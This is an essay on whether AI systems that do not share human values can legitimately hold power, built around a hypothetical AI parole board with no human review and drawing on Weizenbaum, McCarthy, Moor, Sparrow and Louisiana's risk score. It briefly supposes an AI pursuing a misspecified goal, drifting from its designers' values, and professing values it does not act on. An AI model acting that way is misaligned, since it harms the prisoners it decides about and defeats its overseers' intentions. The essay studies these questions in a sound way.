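# Whether AI systems that do not share human values can legitimately hold power and trust

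## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Whether an AI system can legitimately hold power over people is a question in political philosophy and AI governance. It concerns systems that make decisions about human lives, or may soon, and that in some sense do not share human values. The question predates today's systems. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, had to use a checkers program as a clear case of a machine that decides. Today's language models can read a long case file and write a reasoned decision on it.

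Parole is supervised release from prison before a sentence ends. Suppose a state drafts a law to replace its parole board with an AI system. The system reads the prisoner's file, questions the prisoner, and then grants or refuses release, giving reasons. No official reviews the decision or has the power to reverse it.

Parole is a demanding case because so little of the decision is calculation. In *Greenholtz* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court said release depends on an "amalgam of elements", some factual and many of them the board's subjective evaluations. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on Louisiana's parole board until 2024, told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that he mainly considered the prisoner's disciplinary record and completed self-improvement programs, but also whether the warden or the victims supported release.

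### Four ways of not sharing human values

The phrase "does not share human values" can mean at least four things, and each gives a different reason to worry about the parole system.

Saying that an AI system does not share human values can mean that it has no human experience. It has never been imprisoned or feared a prisoner's release. A system with no life of its own to lose may misjudge what five more years in prison means to a man of seventy. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist whom Moor quotes, thought computers so alien to human concerns that nobody should give them a judge's work. But a system without human experience may still have human values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models, in learning to mimic human argument, also learn to reproduce the values implicit in it.

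A system can also describe human values accurately without being moved by them, like an official who can recite the purposes of parole but cares about none of them. What it says about mercy is then a poor guide to what it will do in cases unlike those its makers tested. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, examined something close to this. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models draft possible responses, each expressing a different value. They then compared what ten models chose in these situations with the values the same models professed on a standard questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For the 47 people who took both tests, it was only 0.41. A gap between professed and enacted values therefore doesn't show by itself that a system is unmoved by those values, unless we would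 conclude the same about people. These tests also don't measure how a decision affects whoever makes it. A parole board member who frees a man who then kills someone has to live with that decision. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that moral decisions affect the lives of the people who make them, which is not true of a model.

A third possibility is that the system competently pursues the wrong goals. Researchers use "alignment" to mean how far an AI system pursues what its makers, its users or people at large intend. Suppose the developers trained the parole system to keep new crimes by released prisoners as low as possible. Risk prediction works on groups, and experts told ProPublica that an algorithm may predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend without identifying which 40. A system whose only goal was to minimize new crimes would deny parole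 to all 100, without any malfunction. A parole board that also cares about the 60 who would not reoffend has a much harder decision.

Finally, the system may have no values at all. It takes in text and produces a decision, but no outcome matters to it. The worry in that case is that nobody has judged the prisoner. Any priorities in the decisions came from the people who chose the training data and the cut-off points, perhaps without noticing that they were choosing priorities.

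Whether this last description fits current language models is disputed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes what it calls the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. It also notes that the values models express can change considerably with the wording of the prompt, which suggests that there is little behind them. But Huang and colleagues found that rewording moved models' questionnaire answers by 9.3 percent on average and their choices in concrete situations by only 2.5 percent. Those choices are steady, though steadiness alone does not show that a model has values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that the mechanisms that select a model's answers do not separate knowledge from values, so values always guide the answer in the background. If that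 is right, the description may fit a simple scoring formula but not a language model.

Resolving one of these worries does not necessarily resolve the others. Even if tests showed that the parole system pursues exactly the goals the legislature gave it, a prisoner could still object that nobody who has lived a human life had considered his case.

### Power, authority and trust

One agent has power over another when it can substantially affect the other's interests, options or beliefs. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024), a study of automated systems as instruments of power, cites parole as one of the most serious powers a state has over its citizens. For Lazar, whether a machine can hold such power itself depends on control. A program that merely applies rules someone wrote in advance may be only a tool, and the power belongs to the people who put it in place. If a system has learned its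 own way of deciding, and works at a speed and scale beyond its designers' effective control, then perhaps the system itself exercises power. The parole system without review comes close to this second case, although the legislature could still repeal the law.

Authority is a right to decide for others, which is different from being able to make them comply. A hacker who could open any cell through a prison's computers would have power over who gets out, but no authority to decide it. Political philosophers also speak of effective, or de facto, authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a body as having this kind of authority when it claims the right to rule and enough people acquiesce, whether or not it has that right.

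Legitimacy is the moral rightfulness of holding and using power. Passing the parole law would make the system's decisions legally binding, but not necessarily legitimate. A legitimate institution can also make wrong decisions. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. Similarly, a parole board can refuse a man it ought to have freed and still be the body entitled to refuse him. Philip Pettit's theory also allows the reverse, a just social order that is illegitimate because the state imposed it in the wrong way. That possibility matters here because a machine might make very good decisions without holding its power legitimately.

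The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in a different sense, to mean people's belief in the system that rules them. This report uses "perceived legitimacy" for the belief that those who hold and use power do so rightfully. Surveys and experiments can measure it. Prisoners might accept the AI system's rulings without complaint even if it had no right to make them, or resent a human board that did have the right.

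Reliance is counting on something to behave in a certain way, as people count on a bridge to hold. Trust is reliance that also expects goodwill or kept commitments, so it can be betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, whose owner may be disappointed when it breaks but is not betrayed. The philosopher Annette Baier, who made this distinction central, thought trust adds an expectation of goodwill. Others reply that people trust strangers without presuming goodwill, and explain trust by a moral commitment or an obligation instead.

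Calvin Alexander, a 70-year-old prisoner in Louisiana, had taken classes, learned a trade and kept his disciplinary record clean. Two months before his parole hearing, officials wrote that a computed risk score had made him ineligible. He told ProPublica that he felt "betrayed". On Baier's account, that complaint makes sense against the officials who had let him count on a hearing, but little sense against the formula behind the score.

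Past a certain point, the more one party monitors and constrains another, the less it trusts the other. A state that let an AI system decide parole without any human checks would have to trust the system, or rely on it as completely as drivers rely on a bridge.

Delegation means giving another party the power to decide while keeping some responsibility for how that power is used. The party that delegates is the principal, and the party that decides is the agent. In the parole example, the legislature is the principal, the AI system is the agent, and the prisoner, who has the most at stake, is neither.

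Any delegation raises the separate questions of whether the agent can decide well and whether the decision is the agent's to make. Moor calls these the ability and the power to make decisions, and counts authority as part of the power. Many people may be able to make the decisions a president of the United States makes, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, and that power comes from an election under the Constitution. Marabella can presumably read a parole file as well today as he did in 2024, but he no longer has a say in who is released.

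Tests can investigate a system's ability. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Plausible answers are not enough to prove that a system has this ability, according to a *Nature* paper described by UAB, the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The researchers, some of them at Google DeepMind, want better evidence before anyone relies on a model for tasks such as allocating organ transplants. Such evidence would show how well the parole system decides, but it would not put the system in office, just as an excellent exam result does not make a law student a judge.

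### Four grades of position

The stakes also depend on the position the system holds. The lowest is adviser, where the system supplies material or a recommendation and a person decides. Canada's prison service has run a small trial, on anonymized or synthetic data, of an AI tool that helps staff draft prisoners' criminal profiles (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Canada testing AI to profile federal inmates, raising bias and rights concerns*). A civil liberties advocate warned that such a tool could copy old errors into new records and so affect parole. A similar concern has come up in Australia, where an independent review of Tasmania's Parole Board will cover any inaccurate or unreliable AI-generated material in its cases (Carolino, 2026, *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance*).

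Advice can influence decisions more than its formal status suggests. Louisiana's risk score, TIGER, began as a way to work out which classes or counseling a prisoner needed. The parole process began taking it into account too in 2018, and some board members then refused to release anyone with a moderate or high score. Others questioned it. In 2021 a member asked Alonzo Allen, a prisoner with a moderate score, whether the score might be wrong. Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to free him.

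A system can also be a decider under review, meaning that its decision takes effect unless a person changes it. The value of this arrangement depends on what the reviewer may examine, which can be very little even when the decider is a human board. In a Massachusetts case, a prisoner named Rodriguez challenged parole denials that relied on a risk tool, and the board would not let him examine how the tool treated his age or his good behavior. EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Sidesteps Important Algorithmic Justice Issue* (2022) recounts that the court held it could review whether the board had considered certain factors, but not how. A reviewer with such narrow powers would catch few of an AI system's mistakes.

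The parole proposal belongs to the next grade, the decider without review. Louisiana has come closest to it. Since 2024, only prisoners with a low-risk score may go before the parole board, and experts told ProPublica that no other state uses such scores to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Most of the factors in the score come from the prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest, and Alexander said officials told him that nothing he did could change his score.

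Still, the Louisiana rule differs from the proposal in two ways. The score can only rule out parole, and a prisoner with a low score still needs the vote of a human panel. Lawmakers also chose to make the score decisive, so by Lazar's test of control the power seems to be theirs. ProPublica later counted 185 people paroled in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the two years before, but the rule's own effect is hard to isolate. The state had also begun to require unanimous votes and longer clean records, and the pool of eligible prisoners had been shrinking for years.

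At the highest grade, the system sets the goals. It would decide what parole is for and how to weigh a prisoner's reform against the risk to the public, and it could later change both decisions. Louisiana's legislature made a choice of this kind when it abolished parole for nearly all new offenders. Moor could imagine good reasons for letting computers make decisions that no human may override, but he would have permanently barred them from this grade.

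There are four positions on how far up this scale an AI system may go. The first is that only those who share the human condition should judge people, however well a machine performs. The second is that people can state their values, or a machine can learn them, without the machine having lived a human life. The third is that legal rules and duties can bind an official even if his private values are nothing like those of the people he serves. The fourth is that good values and good judgment would not give an AI system any right to decide, even if it had them.

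## The case that only those who share the human condition should judge people

Joseph Weizenbaum, who taught computer science at MIT, made the best-known case for this position in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, most famously in the manner of a psychotherapist. Berry notes in *The Limits of Computation* that it needed little code to produce humanlike replies. People still confided in it. According to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, some sat at the terminal for hours, and others refused to let Weizenbaum record what they had typed because it was private. He had hoped ELIZA would dampen enthusiasm for thinking machines, and its reception disturbed him.

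### What Weizenbaum did and did not claim

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could attain, and that it was wrong to call something impossible for computers only because nobody yet knew how to make them do it. He was replying to a hostile review by McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, and denied McCarthy's reading of his book as a prediction that computers would never be very intelligent.

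Weizenbaum argued that people acquire knowledge through their experience of the world, a process he called socialization. A child, for example, learns what a promise is partly when someone breaks one. A computer may learn from experience too, but its experience will necessarily differ from a person's. He concluded that its intelligence will always be alien to human intelligence in some human affairs, including psychotherapy and the work of a judge. Most of what computers do falls outside these areas, and he rejected the charge that his view made him an enemy of science or technology.

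In the book, Weizenbaum allowed that a computer might sometimes reach correct decisions in these matters, but he objected that it would reach them on bases no human being should accept. Suppose prisoners who write short letters home rarely reoffend, and the parole system releases a man because his letters are short. He does not reoffend, so the decision was correct, but nothing he did to change his life played any part in it. Even a long record of correct decisions reached this way would not have satisfied Weizenbaum.

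Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, a memo from Stanford's AI laboratory, boiled the book's 280 pages down to an informal argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to bring about the treatment of people as less than "whole persons".
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe.
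3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that anyone who decides about a person without fully understanding his problems treats him as less than whole. But that premise would also disqualify many people from judging others. No parole board member fully understands what twenty years in a cell have done to the man in front of her. A defender of Weizenbaum can answer that the board member understands enough, because she has felt fear, boredom and regret herself. That may well be true, but this answer lowers the standard from full understanding to enough understanding, and the defender then has to say how much is enough and why a machine could never have it.

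Buchanan questioned the idea of the whole person, because people sometimes want anonymous treatment, as they do when voting. An election official who considered each voter's character and troubles before counting the ballot would be doing something terrible. Buchanan also objected that Weizenbaum's view, taken to its extreme, makes the worst human decision maker better qualified than the best possible program. He preferred to leave programs in the hands of competent managers who understand the basis of a program's decisions and are able and willing to override them. He also thought a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. The parole system could do both, but it would lack Buchanan's other safeguard, because nobody could override it.

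Buchanan's sharpest criticism was of how Weizenbaum drew the line between permitted and forbidden tasks. Weizenbaum urged people to have the courage to refuse when an "inner voice" tells them an act is wrong, and he asked why the obligation to protect life from being treated as an object should need explaining. Buchanan called this irrationalism. Nobody knows what another person's conscience tells him, so learning that he consulted it offers little reassurance. The criticism seems right, at least for public decisions. If a legislature bans AI parole decisions and this keeps some prisoners locked up who would otherwise have been released, they are entitled to a reason.

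### Competence, the wrong to the prisoner, and the way people see themselves

Weizenbaum made one claim about competence, another about the wrong done to the person judged, and a third about how people come to see themselves. Buchanan's version makes these look like a single chain of reasoning, but evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

The claim about competence is that a machine without a human upbringing will misunderstand some human cases. A judge who grew up in a distant culture may also misunderstand people, for example by taking a lowered gaze for guilt when it is a sign of respect. Yet few people would permanently bar her from the bench. She can learn the local manners, and she already knows what it is to be ill, to depend on others and to lose someone. If that is why she may judge, the qualification must be something more basic than shared values, such as having a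 body and a life that can go badly, since her values may differ a good deal from the defendant's. An AI system might know the local customs far better than she does and still lack that qualification.

It is harder to say now than in 1976 how much a computer's lack of human experience affects the quality of its decisions. Buchanan's second proposition depends on a computer having only what people can put into language. Today's language models have been trained on an enormous quantity of human writing, including accounts of millions of childhoods, and may have absorbed human values from it. They still lack whatever nobody has written down, but it is hard to give an example because describing one begins to put it into writing.

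Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told a panel that AI "is of us, but not actually us", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them Yet*. She also warned that a model which starts out in line with human values can drift into behavior its designers would find deeply problematic. Both remarks could be true of a machine that decides most cases well. McCarthy and Moor treated competence as something to test by experiment, and on this point their argument is the stronger one. If the only objection to the parole system were that it would misjudge people, good enough results would answer that objection.

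The claim about the wrong done to the person judged doesn't depend on results. Weizenbaum illustrated it with surgeons. He wrote that a surgeon needs some psychological distance from the patient to cut into living flesh, but should still retain some perception of the patient as a whole person. Many surgeons eventually lose that perception and come to see patients, and finally everyone including themselves, as objects. Such a surgeon may operate as well as ever, so if he still wrongs his patients, the wrong lies in how he regards them.

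A parole hearing gives more room for regard than an operation does. When a Louisiana board member asked Alonzo Allen whether his risk score might be mistaken, the member treated him as someone with something to say about his own life. An AI system could ask the same question and change its decision based on the answer. Weizenbaum would say that it still had no perception of Allen as a person. But another Louisiana case counts against relying too much on human judges. Human legislators wrote the rule under which Calvin Alexander's classes, trade and clean record counted for nothing, and human officials applied it to him. Even if sharing the human condition is necessary for treating a prisoner as a whole person, Alexander's case shows that it is not sufficient.

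Weizenbaum's remaining claim is about the effect on everybody else. He and McCarthy agreed that psychotherapy is sometimes worth doing, and McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a machine doing it if the patients got better. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what it did to the patient and the surgeon. He feared that a machine's patients would learn to regard themselves as mere objects, and that this view of human beings would do more harm to human culture than any cure could justify. The same fear applies to parole, where citizens who know that a machine may decide how many years they spend in prison might start to see themselves as they imagine the machine represents them, as a bundle of risk factors.

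This claim could be true even if every decision were correct and every prisoner content. It is also a prediction about a whole culture, which Weizenbaum offered as a belief without much evidence. ELIZA gives it little support, because the people who confided in the program were treating a machine as a person, which is a different mistake from treating oneself as a machine. The first mistake might lead to the second, but the story of ELIZA doesn't establish that it does.

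### A judge who could stand where the prisoner stands

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) try to build an objection to AI judges that doesn't depend on machines making errors or on a prediction about culture. They argue from democratic equality that those who decide should be exposed in turn to decisions of the same kind, which they call role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict knows that he could one day be a defendant, so he judges with the thought "there but for the grace of God go I". This makes the jury seem less like an outside power and more like citizens ruling themselves. They concede that nobody invented the jury for this purpose, but they think role-reversibility explains some of its central features and is among the best reasons for keeping it.

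On this argument, a judge must be at risk of facing the same judgment, however well he understands it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A parole board member qualifies, even if he has no imagination, because he could commit a crime, go to prison and come before a board himself. An AI system faces no such risk, so it would not qualify even if it understood imprisonment better than any former prisoner.

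This argument has some force against a judge who could never face any charge at all. Rulers above the law were in that position, and people had good reasons for getting rid of them that had little to do with how well they judged. The argument is weaker against a judge who could never face the particular charge before him. In English law, only a mother can commit infanticide, so a man who tries such a case will never be accused of it. American immigration judges are citizens, and the government cannot lawfully deport citizens. Few people think that these judges lack the standing to decide.

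Defenders of role-reversibility can reply that the roles need to be reversible only in general. The male judge is subject to the criminal law, even if not to the part he applies to the woman in the dock. This reply allows him to judge her, but it weakens the argument, because he can no longer think that he might have been in her place, only that some court could try him for something. Visiting judges are hard to fit into even the general version. Hong Kong's highest court has long included judges from Britain and Australia, who help to settle law that mostly governs other people. If such judges are acceptable, then exposure to one's own rulings is a matter of degree, and other safeguards can make up for having less of it.

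Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, challenges the argument more directly. He accepts that role-reversibility is necessary when the judges are human, but he regards it as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. One such end might be to stop judges from favoring people like themselves. An AI system has no family or social class to favor, although its owners do, which is a separate problem. Another end might be to restrain cruelty. The legislators who set the system's rules could go to prison under them, so they would have a motive to keep the rules bearable.

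The disagreement is about whether role-reversibility is valuable only for its effects. If it is, Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right that we should look for substitutes and see how well they work. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think it also matters in itself that equals judge equals, and no safeguard built into a machine could supply that. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) describe this as a deontic reason for keeping some decisions human, meaning one that holds even if machines produce better results in every way.

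The later article also ties the idea to mercy, which it traces through ancient philosophy from Anaximander to Seneca. It argues that someone who could be in the prisoner's place can show him mercy, and that a humane legal system needs mercy, which cannot be automated even in principle. One objection is that the parole system could release some prisoners whom its own rules gave it grounds to keep. A possible reply is that such leniency is just another rule. A legislature that tells the system to be lenient in one case out of ten has adopted a somewhat milder parole policy, not shown mercy. On this understanding, mercy requires a person who was free to be harsh and who saw himself in the prisoner, so almost by definition machines cannot be merciful. It remains open how much this should matter to a prisoner who would be released on the same day either way.

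### Deciding for the right reasons

Some prisoners would say it matters a great deal why the parole board released them. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned this thought into a general argument while looking for an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could never remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) explains and criticizes their argument.

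They first claim that a machine can exercise moral judgment only if such judgment can be reduced to a complete list of principles, which many moral philosophers think is impossible. John McDowell, for instance, argued that any code, however subtle, will sometimes strike us as wrong when applied mechanically. Philosophical Disquisitions answers that machine learning avoids the problem, because a program can infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases. Current language models support this reply, since no one wrote out a full moral code for them.

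Purves and his colleagues have a second argument, which applies even if the machine makes excellent decisions. In a hypothetical case, a human soldier with sound moral judgment is slow and often misreads the battlefield, so he picks a wrong target 20 percent of the time. A weapon with no grasp of moral reasons does so 5 percent of the time. Critics conclude that the weapon is the better choice. The three philosophers grant that this objection has some force, but reply that the weapon only conforms to morality, and that the ethics of war requires those who fight to act for the right reasons.

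To show that reasons matter apart from results, they describe a soldier who enlists in a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. He kills only people he may lawfully kill, yet his conduct is disturbing. The same reasoning applies to parole. Suppose a board member refuses to release a dangerous prisoner because of the prisoner's race. The prisoner has a serious complaint, even though any fair board would also have refused.

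A decision made for bad reasons can therefore wrong someone even when it is correct. The parole system, however, feels no hatred. To extend the argument to it, Purves and his colleagues need a case in which someone acts without good reasons but also without bad ones. They use a sociopathic soldier, to whom moral considerations mean nothing. The judicial equivalent is a judge who rules well but feels nothing.

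A judge who lacks sympathy may still be conscientious. She feels no pity for anyone, but she treats a prisoner's reform as a reason to free him and would be ashamed to ignore it. Kant thought that a person who helps others from duty, without any sympathy, shows moral worth, and we need not hold judges to a stricter standard. Another judge without sympathy has merely learned which rulings earn approval, and a prisoner's reform does not matter to him in itself. If the sceptics about machine values are right, an AI system resembles this second judge. If his colleagues discovered his indifference after twenty years of good rulings, they would be unlikely to reopen all his cases, but they probably would not look for more judges like him.

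Purves and his colleagues rely on this difference. An army that knows a few sociopaths will slip through its recruitment is different from one that sends large numbers of them to fight as a policy. Putting an AI system in charge of parole would likewise be a policy. But part of the reluctance to recruit the unmoved judge surely comes from a worry about reliability, because we suspect he will stop ruling well as soon as it suits him. If we could be certain of his future rulings, the reluctance would shrink but probably not disappear, and only what remained would support the right-reasons argument.

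Proponents of the argument say that the reason against autonomous weapons is always present but can be outweighed, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Critics doubt even this limited claim. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* calls the in-principle argument unsound. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) compares the weapons with real soldiers, who will probably act for the right reasons in most cases but will sometimes act out of hatred or revenge. It argues that sending a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is better than sending a person who might, and that preferring human soldiers makes sense only if we picture ideal ones. The same comparison applies to parole boards, and is at least as uncomfortable there, because a board member's reasons are so hard to see from outside.

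### Why Sparrow thinks machines cannot be moral

This leaves open whether a machine could one day act for moral reasons. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, thinks it could not, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Sparrow asks readers to imagine Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists. He follows its advice and sleeps well.

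Most readers will feel that something has gone wrong here, even if the app's advice was good. Sparrow contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and with Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to fix his car. Nobody thinks Brian or Charles shallow. Anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him, and the answer would be just as good. Adam's decision is different because it is his own. If he comes to regret it, he will feel remorse for what he did, and the app's excellent record will be no comfort.

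The force of moral advice also depends on who gives it. A sentence that is profound from someone who has lived through a terrible choice can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Sparrow says that a person with moral authority stands behind her words, and that other people judge whether she does from her life, her face and her voice. A machine has no life that could show it understood what was at stake. It might help us as a book does, but we could never tell a wise machine from a foolish one, so Sparrow concludes that neither word applies to machines.

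A decision is an ethical decision for a person or machine, in Sparrow's sense, only if we can sensibly imagine them feeling remorse over it and having a life that guilt could ruin or forgiveness could change. Engineers could build something that looks like remorse. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes and so ought to be able to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A parole system that corrected itself when people blamed it would be more useful than one that did not, but Sparrow would deny that this was remorse. In his view, no amount of output could settle whether the system's display matched anything inside it.

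It is not clear that the unmoved judge meets this strict standard. He has a face and a history, but if he really cannot feel remorse, his rulings are no more ethical decisions for him than the machine's are for it. We can still say that he ought to feel remorse and is failing as a human being, which would be an odd thing to say of a machine, but this difference may not help a prisoner. The judge from another culture does not have this problem. People may misread her face for a while, but they have every reason to think it expresses real feelings.

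A bigger problem for applying Sparrow's argument to courts is that Adam's dilemma is his own because Zack is his father, whereas a judge whose father was the defendant would have to leave the case. Legal systems work to keep decisions from depending on who makes them. If two parole board members would decide the same file differently because of their own pasts, we normally count that as a defect. So law tries to exclude much of what Sparrow finds essential to ethics, but not all of it. Parole rules leave a good deal to judgment, and somebody has to take responsibility for that judgment.

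Sparrow argues that if machines cannot be ethical, the people who design or use them are making the ethical decisions and are responsible for whatever the machines do, including what those people did not foresee. In the parole system, these people would be the developers and legislators, who would in effect be deciding about prisoners they had never heard of. Sparrow thinks this may be a strong reason not to use AI where the stakes are high enough. The point deserves weight even from readers who find his views about faces and remorse hard to accept, because it depends only on the premise that responsibility for a decision should lie with someone who has considered the case.

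### People whom human judges have treated badly

The human judge in these arguments has mostly been decent. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, replied to Weizenbaum that people whom human judges have treated badly, including women and minorities, might well prefer an impartial machine. A defendant who expects contempt from a human judge doesn't lose much if the judge is instead a machine without human feelings.

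Decades later, in *Panic and Privilege*, McCorduck (2020) went further and questioned the motives behind the alarm about AI. She observed that most of the people who raised it in the 2010s were privileged white men who had always been the smartest people around and were not used to having their worldview overruled. She borrowed the "male gaze" from the film critic Laura Mulvey, who had argued that films treat women as objects that carry meaning and never as people who make it. McCorduck thought frightened men wanted to keep AI in a similar position.

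As an account of Weizenbaum this is doubtful. His Jewish family fled Nazi Germany in the 1930s, so he had seen early what officials can do to people they regard as less than whole. His motives would not show that his argument was wrong anyway. McCorduck also wrote that people have several competing definitions of fairness and that responsibility for what AI systems do was still an open question. This weakens her earlier reply, because a machine is impartial only by some standard, and someone has to choose that standard. Louisiana's risk score applies one formula to everybody, and it counts an early arrest against a man for life, even if he was arrested because of where he lived.

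But the reply seriously weakens the arguments in this section. Role-reversibility is supposed to make judges think that they could be in the defendant's place, but a prosperous judge in a safe neighborhood may never think this about a poor defendant, even though the judge could also be prosecuted. The right-reasons argument is weaker still for a defendant who has grounds to expect the judge to decide for the wrong reasons. And many defendants say no court has ever seen them as the whole person Weizenbaum describes. A machine therefore has to be compared with the judges people actually get, though none of this makes it good at judging or gives it a right to judge.

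Another possibility is to ask the person being judged. In many American courts, a defendant may give up a jury and have a judge decide alone. A prisoner might similarly choose an AI system over the parole board. If the objection is that being judged by a machine wrongs the person, then his free consent largely answers it, as a patient's consent does in surgery. But a prisoner who picks the machine because the board is known to be hostile has little real choice. Nor can he consent for everyone else. If Weizenbaum was right about how people would come to see themselves, the harm would extend to citizens who never had a parole hearing. The equality that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend also belongs to the whole public, so one prisoner cannot waive it.

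## The case that values can be stated or learned without being lived

Weizenbaum called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that we cannot tell a computer. Anyone who thinks people can state their values would consider the question fair, and would expect the answer to be "nothing", or at least nothing that a good decision needs.

Writers usually credit the question to John McCarthy, who certainly held the view behind it. The attribution rests on Weizenbaum's book, which recounts a challenge from McCarthy in nearly these words. The passage about obscenity, which Moor quotes, does not name anyone. McCarthy replied to Weizenbaum in 1976 and again in 1986 but neither claimed nor disowned the question. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), he asked instead what "obscenity" meant and how a poor graduate student in AI could be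 sure of not committing it.

### What judges seem to use

*Man and machine* (2026) collects studies that compare the factors judges claim to weigh with the factors that predict their rulings. Judges setting bail claim to consider the charges, the criminal record, and the defendant's job and local ties, but Ebbesen and Konecni found in 1975 that they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule using only two factors best fit the decisions of 75.5 percent of participants. American federal courts apply tests with up to thirteen factors to decide whether shoppers would confuse two trademarks, but Beebe found that they appear to use two, the similarity of the marks and the closeness of the goods.

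Anyone could give a computer a two-factor rule. But these studies measure what predicts rulings, which may differ from what makes them good. A judge who follows the prosecutor's recommendation also relies on the prosecutor's view of the case, so the simple rule still depends on human judgment.

*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) argues that trial judges watch witnesses for inconsistencies, reactions and emotions, and interpret them with social knowledge that is hard to learn from text. Parole boards do something similar when they question prisoners. This is a problem for a system that only reads, because its input is too limited. But it doesn't follow that the knowledge has to come from living a human life. A system might learn it by watching a great many people.

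### McCarthy's counterexample

McCarthy answered Weizenbaum's argument from experience by pointing out that people who are deaf and blind still develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everybody else's. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two. She learned language from words her teacher spelled into her palm, and went on to write books and campaign for women's right to vote. If someone can understand so much without sight or hearing, that understanding cannot depend on having the usual experiences.

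But Keller shared almost everything else with the people around her. She had been hungry and ill, she had a family that comforted and scolded her, and she knew that she would die. Her teacher could teach her the word for water because Keller felt water running over her hand. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, reports that Weizenbaum's examples of what a computer could never know included what it is to touch things and what two young people in love feel when they hold hands. Deaf-blind people still have touch. McCarthy's example removes two senses but keeps the body and the upbringing that Weizenbaum thought essential.

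Perhaps no human example can show whether values can be understood without being lived. A doctor who has never given birth may understand labor pains well enough to treat them, but she has felt other pains and can reason from those. An AI system has none to reason from, and because every human being has felt some, comparisons between people cannot show how far understanding can go without any.

In *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) put no limit on people's eventual ability to understand human beings well enough to write that understanding into a program. He thought a program might also learn by scientific experiment how people work, and come to know more about them than they know about themselves, as people have done with viruses, bacteria, dogs and apes. He called this "just an opinion" and didn't think the problem was ready to attack.

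A machine could plausibly learn what humans value without sharing their experience, just as people learned how bacteria reproduce without living as bacteria. But people have used much of that knowledge to kill bacteria. A system could likewise understand prisoners thoroughly and care no more about them than a microbiologist cares about her cultures. McCarthy's analogy therefore supports the claim that a machine could describe human values, but it does not show whether the machine would act on them.

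### Moor's tests of competence

Moor thought that for most intellectual tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match humans, and in a 1979 paper he set out what would count as evidence. Weizenbaum had compared computers to outsiders in a foreign culture, who are bound to decide things on grounds that are wrong for that culture. Moor replied that Weizenbaum was confusing a lack of information with a lack of competence. An outside physician may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone in it, and a computer may be very good at deciding how to treat an infection even though it never has one.

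The physician is a convenient example for Moor because doctor and patient mostly agree on what recovery is. He knew that many decisions lack this agreement, and he proposed different evidence for different kinds of decisions.

Some decisions have clear standards, meaning that anyone can classify each one as correct or incorrect. In Moor's example of betting on horses, a bettor who regularly picks winners is competent even if he can't explain how he does it, and good explanations don't make up for regular losses. Other decisions have fuzzy standards, meaning that at least some of them are hard to classify. Nobody can count how many correct grades a professor has given, but a colleague can check the reasons for each grade. Moor put more weight on justifications the fuzzier the standards were.

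Moor thought computers could already supply some justifications for their decisions. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics, applied more than 200 rules and could explain how it had reached a conclusion or why it had requested a piece of information. In a preliminary evaluation, experts accepted its recommendations in 75 percent of cases, and they sometimes disagreed with each other about the right treatment. Moor could imagine a computer judge whose justifications ranged from detailed precedents to a superb philosophical theory of justice. If experts found those justifications as good as the best human ones, he saw no reason to deny the computer's competence.

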